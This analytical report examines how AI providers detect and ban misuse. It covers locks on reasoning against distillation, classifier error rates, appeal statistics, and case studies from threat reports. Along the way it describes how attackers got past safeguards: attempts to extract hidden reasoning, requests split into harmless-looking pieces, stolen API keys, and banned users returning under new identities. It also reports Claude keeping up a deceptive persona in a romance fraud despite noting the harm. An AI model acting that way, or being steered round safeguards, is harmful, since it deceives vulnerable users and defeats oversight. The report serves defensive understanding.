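Some legitimate work gets harder. Many customers shorten long conversations by replacing the early part with a summary, and Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason customers have to change their software. It offers its own summarising feature as a substitute. Deleting private information also gets harder. If a pupil types in a home address and the firm removes it from the history, Anthropic tells the firm to remove every later thinking block too.

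The lock guarantees only that when Claude reads an old thinking block, the text before it is the original text. A customer can still add a new message that tries to persuade Claude to reveal its reasoning, so the lock doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays secret. Anthropic relies on classifiers to catch such attempts, but they can miss some and flag harmless messages.

OpenAI has built a similar lock. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic does this on request.

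O'Shei, a software developer, thinks hiding reasoning is a mistake because customers pay for it and it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If it is hidden, people may notice the problem only after the damage is done. The objection is serious because it sets one safety concern against another, but it applies more to the encryption than to preserved thinking. The new check takes no readable text away from customers, who were already getting summaries.

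### Where the lock applies

Preserved thinking doesn't cover every model or every account. A separate rule restricts reasoning to the account that produced it, and its coverage differs from that of preserved thinking.

| Model | Must earlier text be unchanged? | Does reasoning work only in its own or a linked account? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes, for all accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
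| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 and older Opus models | No | No |

Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse there. That fits the fake accounts in the September report, but the same report describes middlemen who use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Some of those companies presumably opened their accounts before 31 August, so the exemption would still allow abuse through their stolen keys.

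The last row of the table also matters because Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, neither of which has the lock. Anthropic does prevent older models from reading the newest models' reasoning, so a copier can't take a thinking block from Fable 5.2 to a model with weaker safeguards.

Coverage across cloud services is better, since Anthropic lists preserved thinking on all six platforms that offer Fable 5.2. The platforms define an account differently. An account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, an Amazon Web Services account on Amazon Bedrock, and a single Google Cloud project on the version that Google manages. Accounts under one parent organisation count as linked, so a large company can still move conversations between its own teams.

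A router is a service that passes a customer's request to one of several providers. One router, OpenRouter, warned customers in its guide to Fable 5.1 that enforcement depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers already returned the error, while others had not yet started to. The same edited conversation could therefore fail with one provider and succeed with another, though OpenRouter told customers not to count on this lasting.

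### What a ban does to stolen transcripts

Banning an account stops future requests but can't take back what the customer has already saved. This is a big weakness against distillation, because the saved material is what the copier wants. A copier might collect encrypted transcripts through thousands of accounts and try to extract the reasoning later from other accounts. Transcripts are also sold. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought some from data vendors that had harvested them from other people's use of Claude.

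On the four models with the account restriction, the copier can no longer recover the hidden reasoning once Anthropic has banned the original account and any accounts linked to it.

Suppose a copier has collected 100,000 thinking blocks and extracted the reasoning from 20,000 of them when its account is banned. The copier keeps that reasoning and all of Claude's visible answers. But the account restriction makes the other 80,000 blocks useless, because the copier can't process them elsewhere.

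Each method depends on the other here. The restriction would barely inconvenience the copier if Anthropic never banned the original account, because the copier could go on using it. A ban without the restriction would leave the copier with the whole collection in usable form. The sooner Anthropic bans the account, the larger the share of the blocks that are still sealed at that point. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack.

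Anthropic says this is one purpose of the restriction. The other is privacy, since the hidden reasoning in a leaked transcript might contain private information. Another Anthropic rule has a similar effect and covers more models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the API can leave out a thinking block if it was produced by another account that is "no longer in good standing". A ban can therefore affect material that the banned customer has already passed on to someone else.

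### Did the copying stop?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence points to a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

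But the figure doesn't show that the lock caused the drop, because Anthropic had changed several things at around the same time. According to 许, it had also:

- added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and, by Anthropic's count, wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests
- tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying
- resumed charging, from 24 September, for requests that its most accurate safeguards block
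- banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

Any of these could explain much of the fall. Anthropic's rollout of the lock offers a possible test, because on Opus 5.5 the rule applies to accounts created on 31 August but not to those created the day before. If extraction were much rarer among the newer accounts, that would be better evidence for the lock than an overall total. The evidence would still be imperfect, since copiers who know about the rule may seek out older accounts.

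Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If copiers took 100 million tokens a week but learned to hide better, so that Anthropic noticed 5 million of them instead of 90 million, the measured amount would fall by 94% while the real amount stayed the same. Nothing suggests this happened, but an outsider can't rule it out. One reason to believe Anthropic is that the defences cost it money. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens.

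OpenAI's main figure comes from a laboratory test. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元, six AI models acted as the attackers. The drop is impressive, and unlike Anthropic's figure, it doesn't depend on catching real copiers. But the test covers only the attacks that OpenAI's testers tried, and a determined company with thousands of accounts may think of others. OpenAI also says it now bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, often whole networks at once, so the attempts have not stopped.

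Extracting less reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean much less copying. In Anthropic's own test, the student trained on summaries still scored 71.8%, against 80.4% with the full reasoning. How much the lock reduces the benefit of copying depends on the student's score before training. If it had started at 70%, losing the full reasoning would remove most of the gain, but if it had started at 40%, most of the gain would remain.

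It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an independent analysis written after the February accusations, treats the size of the benefit as the core question. Eight months later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the US agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector. And copiers who give up on Claude's reasoning may move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did when Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it.

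## How violations are detected and accounts closed

A provider has to find copiers and other rule-breakers before it can ban them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in its investigators' work. They detect suspicious activity, investigate what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, attribute it to whoever is behind it. They then disrupt the activity by banning the accounts, strengthen the company's safeguards using what they learned, and share information with governments or other companies when it is relevant.

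Most bans can't involve all of this. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, too many for investigators to study one by one. Automated systems must account for the great majority, though Anthropic doesn't publish the share.

### Where suspicion comes from

The most general tool is the classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the classifiers on Claude.ai, its chat service, are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to recognise certain violations. Several can monitor the same conversation at once. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar methods, plus blocklists and reasoning models. Google's *Additional usage policies*, which cover the API for its Gemini models, describe automated scans for hate speech, harassment,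 and sexually explicit or dangerous content.

Providers use hash matching to find known child sexual abuse material. A hash is a short code computed from a file, like a fingerprint. Providers compare the hashes of uploaded images with a database of hashes of this material. A match is strong evidence, but the method finds only images that somebody has already identified. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these reports, and a classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018, or about 13%.

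Account metadata is information about an account, such as where the customer connects from, rather than what they write. In OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, one clue was that people wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This looks suspicious because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but a Chinese student in Paris who uses a VPN for privacy would look much the same.

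Other signals come from outside the company. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic says it also gets signals from intelligence partners and public sources. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases as well as Gemini, so Google can learn about an attacker from the victim's side.

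Providers also take reports from users, but some evidence suggests that these get little attention. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the group, which campaigns against online hate, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU reporting system. OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of the 20 reports. The test was small, was run by a critic of the company, and concerned content in ChatGPT rather than other people's accounts, but it is one of the few outside checks on any of these channels.

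### Why most flags can be wrong

Automatic detection is much less reliable than it sounds because malicious accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 0.1% of them are malicious. Its detection system flags 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Malicious accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,950 |

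The system has produced 59,450 flags, and only 16% of them are right. The honest accounts outnumber the malicious ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. In general:

share of flags that are right = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of accounts that are malicious, r is recall (the share of malicious accounts the system flags), and f is the share of honest accounts it flags.

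The formula helps explain why a tip is so useful. Suppose a lead from another company points to 1,000 accounts, of which 300 are malicious. The same system would correctly flag 285 of them and wrongly flag three or four other accounts. About 99% of its flags would be right, because malicious accounts are much more common in this group than among accounts in general.

Without such a lead, a provider that banned every flagged account would lose more than five honest customers for each malicious one. One remedy is human review. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, the provider bans 8,550 malicious accounts and 999 honest ones, so about 90% of its bans are right. However, the reviewers also clear 950 malicious accounts. Review is expensive too, because at ten minutes a flag it would take about 9,900 hours, or more than five people working full time for a year.

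Another remedy is to warn people first. Suppose the provider warns all 59,450 accounts and bans only those its system flags again the next month. If the errors were random, it would ban 9,025 malicious accounts and about 250 honest ones, so 97% of its bans would be correct.

But the errors tend to recur for the same customers. A security researcher who tests software for weaknesses will probably send the same kind of requests next month and be flagged again. If the system flags 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts a second time, the provider bans 9,990 honest customers, and fewer than half of its bans are correct. Warnings also give malicious users more time and a hint to change what they're doing, so it makes sense to skip warnings for the most serious violations.

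All of these numbers are invented, because providers don't publish the real ones.

### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI's EU transparency report gives the clearest description of how people and software divide the work, although it is from 2024. A person usually decides whether something broke the rules, and an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. OpenAI may close an account after repeated misuse, but uploading child sexual abuse material can get an account closed without earlier violations.

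Google's process for the Gemini API is similar. If a project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", Google staff may review it manually and confirm or correct the automated decision.

Reviewers often can't tell from a single request whether a user is breaking the rules. Nimmo and colleagues describe a "gray zone" of prompts that could be part of an abusive operation or innocent, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website. An investigator needs context, such as what else the person asked for and what they did with the answers.

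Part of that context comes from linking accounts. If one person or team runs 20 accounts, each may look harmless alone, and banning one leaves 19. In its June report, OpenAI says it found text and images from its models in posts by a set of probably fake accounts on X. The people behind one group of ChatGPT accounts had uploaded work reports describing their methods for avoiding detection on social media.

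Working out who employs these people is harder. OpenAI thought that one group was probably part of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, but it couldn't identify the other group's institution. It also noted an overlap with an earlier operation but judged this too weak to prove a connection. This caution makes the report more credible. The uncertainty didn't prevent the bans, because a provider can close an account for what somebody did without knowing who they are.

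The published descriptions agree on the main steps but differ in their details:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sanctions | Warning, suspension, termination | Warning, limits on access, termination | Email, usage limits, suspension, closure as a last resort |
| Stated reasons for choosing a sanction | None given | Severity, past violations, legal requirements | Closure is for serious violations |
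| Appeal | Yes | Yes | None described |

Google may start by writing to the customer to understand what they are doing and help them comply, which is the gentlest first step. It can also impose the harshest penalty, because it may close the customer's access to other Google services as well as the Gemini API. For a small firm that keeps its email and documents with Google, this would be much worse than losing access to a model.

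After a ban, the provider can use the case to improve its detection. Anthropic uses its investigators' findings to change its classifiers, policies and products. Google says in a February 2026 report that it uses its own findings to strengthen its classifiers and its model, so a case may also change which requests Gemini refuses.

Providers also share some findings. In the scam case, OpenAI gave other companies and the authorities indicators, which are details that help others recognise the same operation. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but much other sharing is voluntary.

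### What the provider has to see

A provider needs a record of requests to find a pattern across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of somebody who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one will work. A few hundred attempts in a row are obviously an attack, even though a single one may not look suspicious. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be spread even more thinly, across many requests and accounts.

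For this reason, since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that the rule also applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and to the corresponding Mythos models, on every platform that offers them. Under a temporary exception, eligible businesses can now use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

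Other providers keep records more widely. By default, OpenAI still keeps API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if it needs them, and Google keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days.

The objection to the retention rule is that many customers have promised others to keep data from third parties. A law firm has privileged documents, for example, and a drug company has safety reports that only certain people may read. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) describes how Microsoft reportedly limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the rule. According to The Free Press Journal, Microsoft was offering the same model to its business customers at the time.

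Anthropic replies that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It also promises never to train on business customers' data without explicit permission. Anthropic still predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

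This is a good answer to the worry that Anthropic's staff will read confidential documents, but it doesn't help a customer whose contracts forbid sharing them with Anthropic at all.

In August, OpenAI announced a different solution, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer's content stays on storage the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across it. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity, but don't see the content.

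Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a monitoring system, planned for late 2026, that can keep the data in the customer's own cloud account. The system automatically checks for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and flags them to the customer, whose staff investigate.

Both designs protect privacy by reducing the human review that corrects wrong flags. OpenAI can decide on enforcement without reading anything the customer wrote. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can check its own records and choose to show OpenAI the relevant parts, but that means disclosing material the arrangement may have been meant to keep confidential.

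Anthropic's design leaves the judgement to people who know the context, and it should work well if the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. It is much less reassuring if the customer itself is breaking the rules, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen then. The risk is probably small with the large banks that helped with the design, but it would grow if Anthropic offered the same terms to lesser-known firms.

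OpenAI can notify a customer in writing, withdraw zero data retention for particular models, and let its staff review the content that its classifiers flag, if it considers these steps necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

### Other companies' clouds and other companies' users

When a customer buys access to a model through another company's cloud, both the cloud company and the model's provider may monitor how the customer uses it. According to its cloud documentation, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use the most capable models from other providers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Both Google and the model's provider run automated tools on the logs. Google's staff may review flagged prompts, ask the customer for an explanation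 and suspend the customer's access. To use Fable 5 through Google's cloud, customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic.

Microsoft, by contrast, tells customers that when a preview model in its online services requires retention, the model's provider controls how the data is stored and processed.

Monitoring can also differ between customers on the same platform. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts if a classifier flags something suspicious, but it exempts customers who have signed a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard online terms.

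Detection can also fail in places that the provider controls completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The chats were with contractors rather than ordinary customers, but a classifier, like a lock, can only work on routes it covers.

The provider can read a question that a pupil sends through the homework firm, but the metadata describes the firm. If 20 questions about poisons arrive in a week, they might come from 20 pupils studying the same crime novel or from one pupil who has tried 20 times. Only the second case is worrying, and the provider can't tell the two apart unless the firm sends safety identifiers.

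Some providers leave part of the enforcement to their customers. OpenAI, for example, makes API customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. This is reasonable because those customers know their users better than OpenAI does.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic is unusually open about the number of people it bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, and Anthropic put the total for the next six months at 690,000. The primary source for July to December 2025 is the edition that Anthropic (2026) updated on 29 January. These are the full figures, with percentages worked out from Anthropic's rounded totals:

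| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become better at correcting them or more lenient. It doesn't explain the change or say how many bans were for misuse rather than for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

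The number of wrongful bans is even less certain. If Anthropic corrected every mistake on appeal, there were about 42,000 in the first half of 2026. If mistakes were as common among the people who didn't appeal as among those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The real number is probably in between, because wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal, but some of them give up or never try.

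The reversal rate also depends heavily on how many violators appeal. Take the 999 honest customers from the earlier example who lost their accounts despite human review. Suppose 500 of them appeal and the provider reinstates 400. If 500 violators also appeal, without success, the reversal rate is 40%. If 4,500 violators appeal instead, it's 8%, even though the provider has made and corrected the same number of mistakes.

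Comparable figures from other AI providers are hard to find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports (126,597 of the latter in the first half of 2026) but none for bans or appeals. Its EU reports include data on account restrictions, but only for activity in the EU, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the data count warnings as suspensions. Google's policies for the Gemini API include no figures.

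The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among what companies must report under EU law. Under that heading in its report for 2024, OpenAI described its staff training and a 42% improvement in one measure of its moderation model. It didn't give an error rate for closed accounts.

Large online platforms publish more. In a personal analysis of their EU reports for July to December 2025, Maynard found that platforms reversed 39.1% of the complaints they decided. Anthropic's 10.6% is lower, but the comparison is weak because the platforms' figure covers many kinds of decision, including the removal of single posts. A company can also achieve a low reversal rate by rejecting good appeals.

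An independent reviewer could settle some of this if it could see the evidence. In Europe, people can take some disputes with social media companies to outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the centre needs. A reviewer of AI bans could easily face the same problem, and where a customer has zero data retention, the provider may have no content to hand over.

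## What happens before and after a ban

Even when a provider bans the right person, the ban may come too late, and the person may soon be back. Most public evidence on both problems comes from threat reports, whose cases providers select. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so averages over them would reveal little about ordinary misuse. The individual cases still show what a ban interrupts and what it doesn't.

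### Eight operations

The table below covers eight operations. The Chinese espionage case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The campaign against Japan's prime minister comes from OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the campaigns about US technology policy come from OpenAI's June report. The other five are in Anthropic's September report.

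| Operation | Reported length of access | Harm before the ban | What the model refused | What outlasted the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | Start not given; bans spread over ten days | About 30 targets, a handful breached | No lasting refusal described | Access to victims' systems, apparently passed to other teams |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister, 2025 | At least two weeks | Hostile posts with few views | Planning the campaign | The campaign, which ran without ChatGPT |
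| Two campaigns about US technology policy, 2026 | Not given | Posts with little or no engagement | Personal attacks on a dissident | Not stated |
| Dating-app network, 2026 | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people deceived | Almost nothing | Not stated |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Not given | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards | Nothing described | The whole system |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | Not given | One rocket test, which apparently failed | Many requests, but not all | An offline simulation toolkit |
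| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | One month | At least 14 organisations breached | Nothing described | Stolen personal data, already published |
| Russian espionage group | Not given | Email stolen from at least eight organisations | Nothing described | Stolen data |

This record is weakest on how long people had access. Only the figure for the hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) covers a whole campaign. The two weeks in the Japanese case are the time between two requests that OpenAI describes, and the two weeks for the dating apps are the period in which Anthropic counted messages. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic says it detected the group in mid-September 2025 but doesn't say when the group started using Claude.

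Anthropic's September report gives most of the timeline for another case. A small Russian team building software for attack drones opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban, but the report covers activity it disrupted up to August, so the team had at most about three and a half months to do this work before the ban.

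A provider knows when each account opened, when the prohibited work started and when it closed the account. It could easily publish the time between these events without explaining how it detected the work. Until providers do this, outsiders can't estimate how quickly bans usually come.

### How much fits in before the ban

A computer break-in can take less time than investigating it. Anthropic's espionage report gives a sample timeline in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Stealing and sorting the contents of a database took another two to six hours. Anthropic needed ten days to work out the extent of the operation, though it banned accounts during that time.

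Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, were about as fast. According to Anthropic, they began bulk theft at one software company within hours of first getting access. In another break-in, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At this speed, a ban would probably come too late to protect the first victim, though it can still reduce the total number.

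The dating-app network did its harm more gradually, but to many people at once. A China-based studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were Claude playing a character. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. Users had to keep buying credits to talk.

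Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which many apps allow, and showed neither the deception nor the payments. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by connecting the conversations with the business behind them. In a few of the conversations it sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but stayed in character.

Influence operations usually did much less damage before the ban, but the ban may not be what limited the damage. In February, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking user who generated seven posts with one prompt. Accounts on X published six of them. The most successful post got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the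 AI-written text. If so, these operations mainly lacked an audience, and a ban only takes away an easy way to write posts.

Anthropic found the same pattern. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The people who reached the largest real audiences worked for established state media and already had listeners and readers.

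### Outside evidence

Outside sources support some of the providers' accounts of these cases. Anthropic says Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report in July 2026 on one of the Russian espionage group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. In the Japanese case, OpenAI found public posts that matched a hashtag and themes from the user's status report, and anyone can look for those posts. The same OpenAI report describes a scam in which criminals posed as lawyers who recover stolen money, and the FBI has issued a public warning about that scam.

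This outside evidence supports the existence of the operations. It doesn't show how long the operators had access, or whether the bans worked.

The Chinese espionage report is harder to check because it doesn't name the victims or list technical details that would help other investigators recognise the group. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic first put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

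### What refusals achieve

Models refused some of the worst requests in these cases, but the refusals rarely ended an operation. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the operation went ahead without its model. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers, so losing ChatGPT was probably a small setback.

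If OpenAI had closed the account after the first refusal, it would not have seen the status report, which led it to the public posts and revealed much about the wider programme. Leaving an account open can provide intelligence, but it also lets the user keep getting help. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was watching the user at that point.

According to the June report, OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but partly helped another user who asked for the design of a system to monitor people's opinions online. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

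Refusals work best when the request looks bad. Anthropic says that in one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the work came in smaller, harmless-looking parts. Claude refused to profile people or write propaganda for two other Iranian units, but it helped with much of the software they used for surveillance. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a police report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

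### What "disrupted" means

Providers usually say that they "disrupted" an operation. In the weapons section of its September report, Anthropic defines the word to mean that it "banned every account we could link to the actor" and that this "shut down the whole operation".

The first half is a reasonable definition, although it depends on how many accounts the company could link. The second half doesn't follow from the first, and the Yemen case Anthropic describes a few paragraphs later is a counterexample.

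Before the ban, the cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and it used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. It test-fired one rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service, but it found that the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude. The ban ended the cell's use of the Claude accounts that Anthropic could find, but the weapons programme may well have continued.

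Anthropic reports that a single subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks and can compile a dossier on any phone number. At the customer's request, the consultant removed a step that required a warrant. The finished product runs on local computers with local AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its bans "do not affect the deployed product". The ban may slow future improvements because the consultant has lost access to Claude, which was in effect the engineering team.

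How much of an operation survives a ban depends on where its valuable part is stored. Software that Claude writes for a user is on the user's computer as soon as it is written. Stolen data is also out of the provider's reach. The hacktivist was targeting European political parties, media and think tanks. Before losing access, they combined stolen records into a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and published it on the dark web.

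Access to a victim's network can outlast a ban too, but it is easier to take away. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic notified affected organisations where appropriate, and they could then change their passwords and remove the intruders. These warnings may have done more to end the harm than closing the accounts did.

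### The 832 accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a larger sample than the few striking cases that threat reports select. Researchers compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, and gave each actor a risk score.

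The share of the actors scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months. Anthropic presents this rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

The study also found:

- 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware.
- 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.
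- The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to judge skill.
- Risk had no clear connection with whether someone used the API, the chat service or Claude's coding tool.

The Chinese espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used a similar number of techniques to many medium-risk actors. It scored higher because it had built a system that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack with little supervision. A simple detection rule that counts suspicious techniques would have put one of the most dangerous users in the middle of the list.

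The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret because of how Anthropic chose the accounts. The 832 accounts are the subset of its cyber bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Anthropic doesn't say how many it left out, and the amount of detail probably isn't random, since a long, complicated operation leaves more to study than somebody who asks once for a piece of malware.

An invented example shows how selection alone could produce the rise. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 cyber accounts in each half-year, 330 of which are medium risk or higher. In the first half-year, its investigators document 40% of the accounts in each risk group, so 33% of the documented accounts are medium risk or higher. In the second, they concentrate on serious cases and document 73% of the riskier accounts and 28% of the others. The riskier share of documented accounts rises to 56%, even though the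 attackers haven't changed.

Nothing shows that this happened, and more capable models are a plausible reason for a real increase, but the study can't separate the two explanations. It includes only accounts of people Anthropic caught, so it can't show how common cyber misuse is among all customers or what undetected attackers do. People who hide well may differ from those in the sample in important ways. The study also doesn't report how long the accounts were active, so it doesn't fill the gap in the threat reports.

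### Ways back in

A banned user can try to open another account. Anthropic's clearest example of a user who returned successfully began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed giving the chikungunya virus new or stronger properties, which is called gain-of-function research. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

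The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays the platform depended on, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to continue developing the platform.

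The scientists who used the platform had little need to return, because they could still reach Claude through intermediaries with zero data retention. The operator also set the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya work continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts linked to the platform as it finds them.

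Other operators prepare for bans. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects whoever was behind the operation to try again, so it built detection based on how the operation behaved. If this works, Anthropic should catch a returning user sooner, even under a new name.

A tip can also help providers find someone who is active on more than one service. OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had come back to its platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an account used to mass-produce political posts in Kenya.

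Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening accounts. The hacktivist used only stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

When someone misuses a stolen key, the victim is billed for the requests and appears to have made them. If someone stole the homework firm's key, the provider would see an established customer with a valid payment method and thousands of harmless questions about algebra, plus some requests about breaking into a retailer. Closing the account would cut off the pupils, while the thief could switch to another key. Cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one would be better, but somebody first has to notice the theft. The firm can limit the damage in advance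 by setting its account to accept requests only from its own internet addresses.

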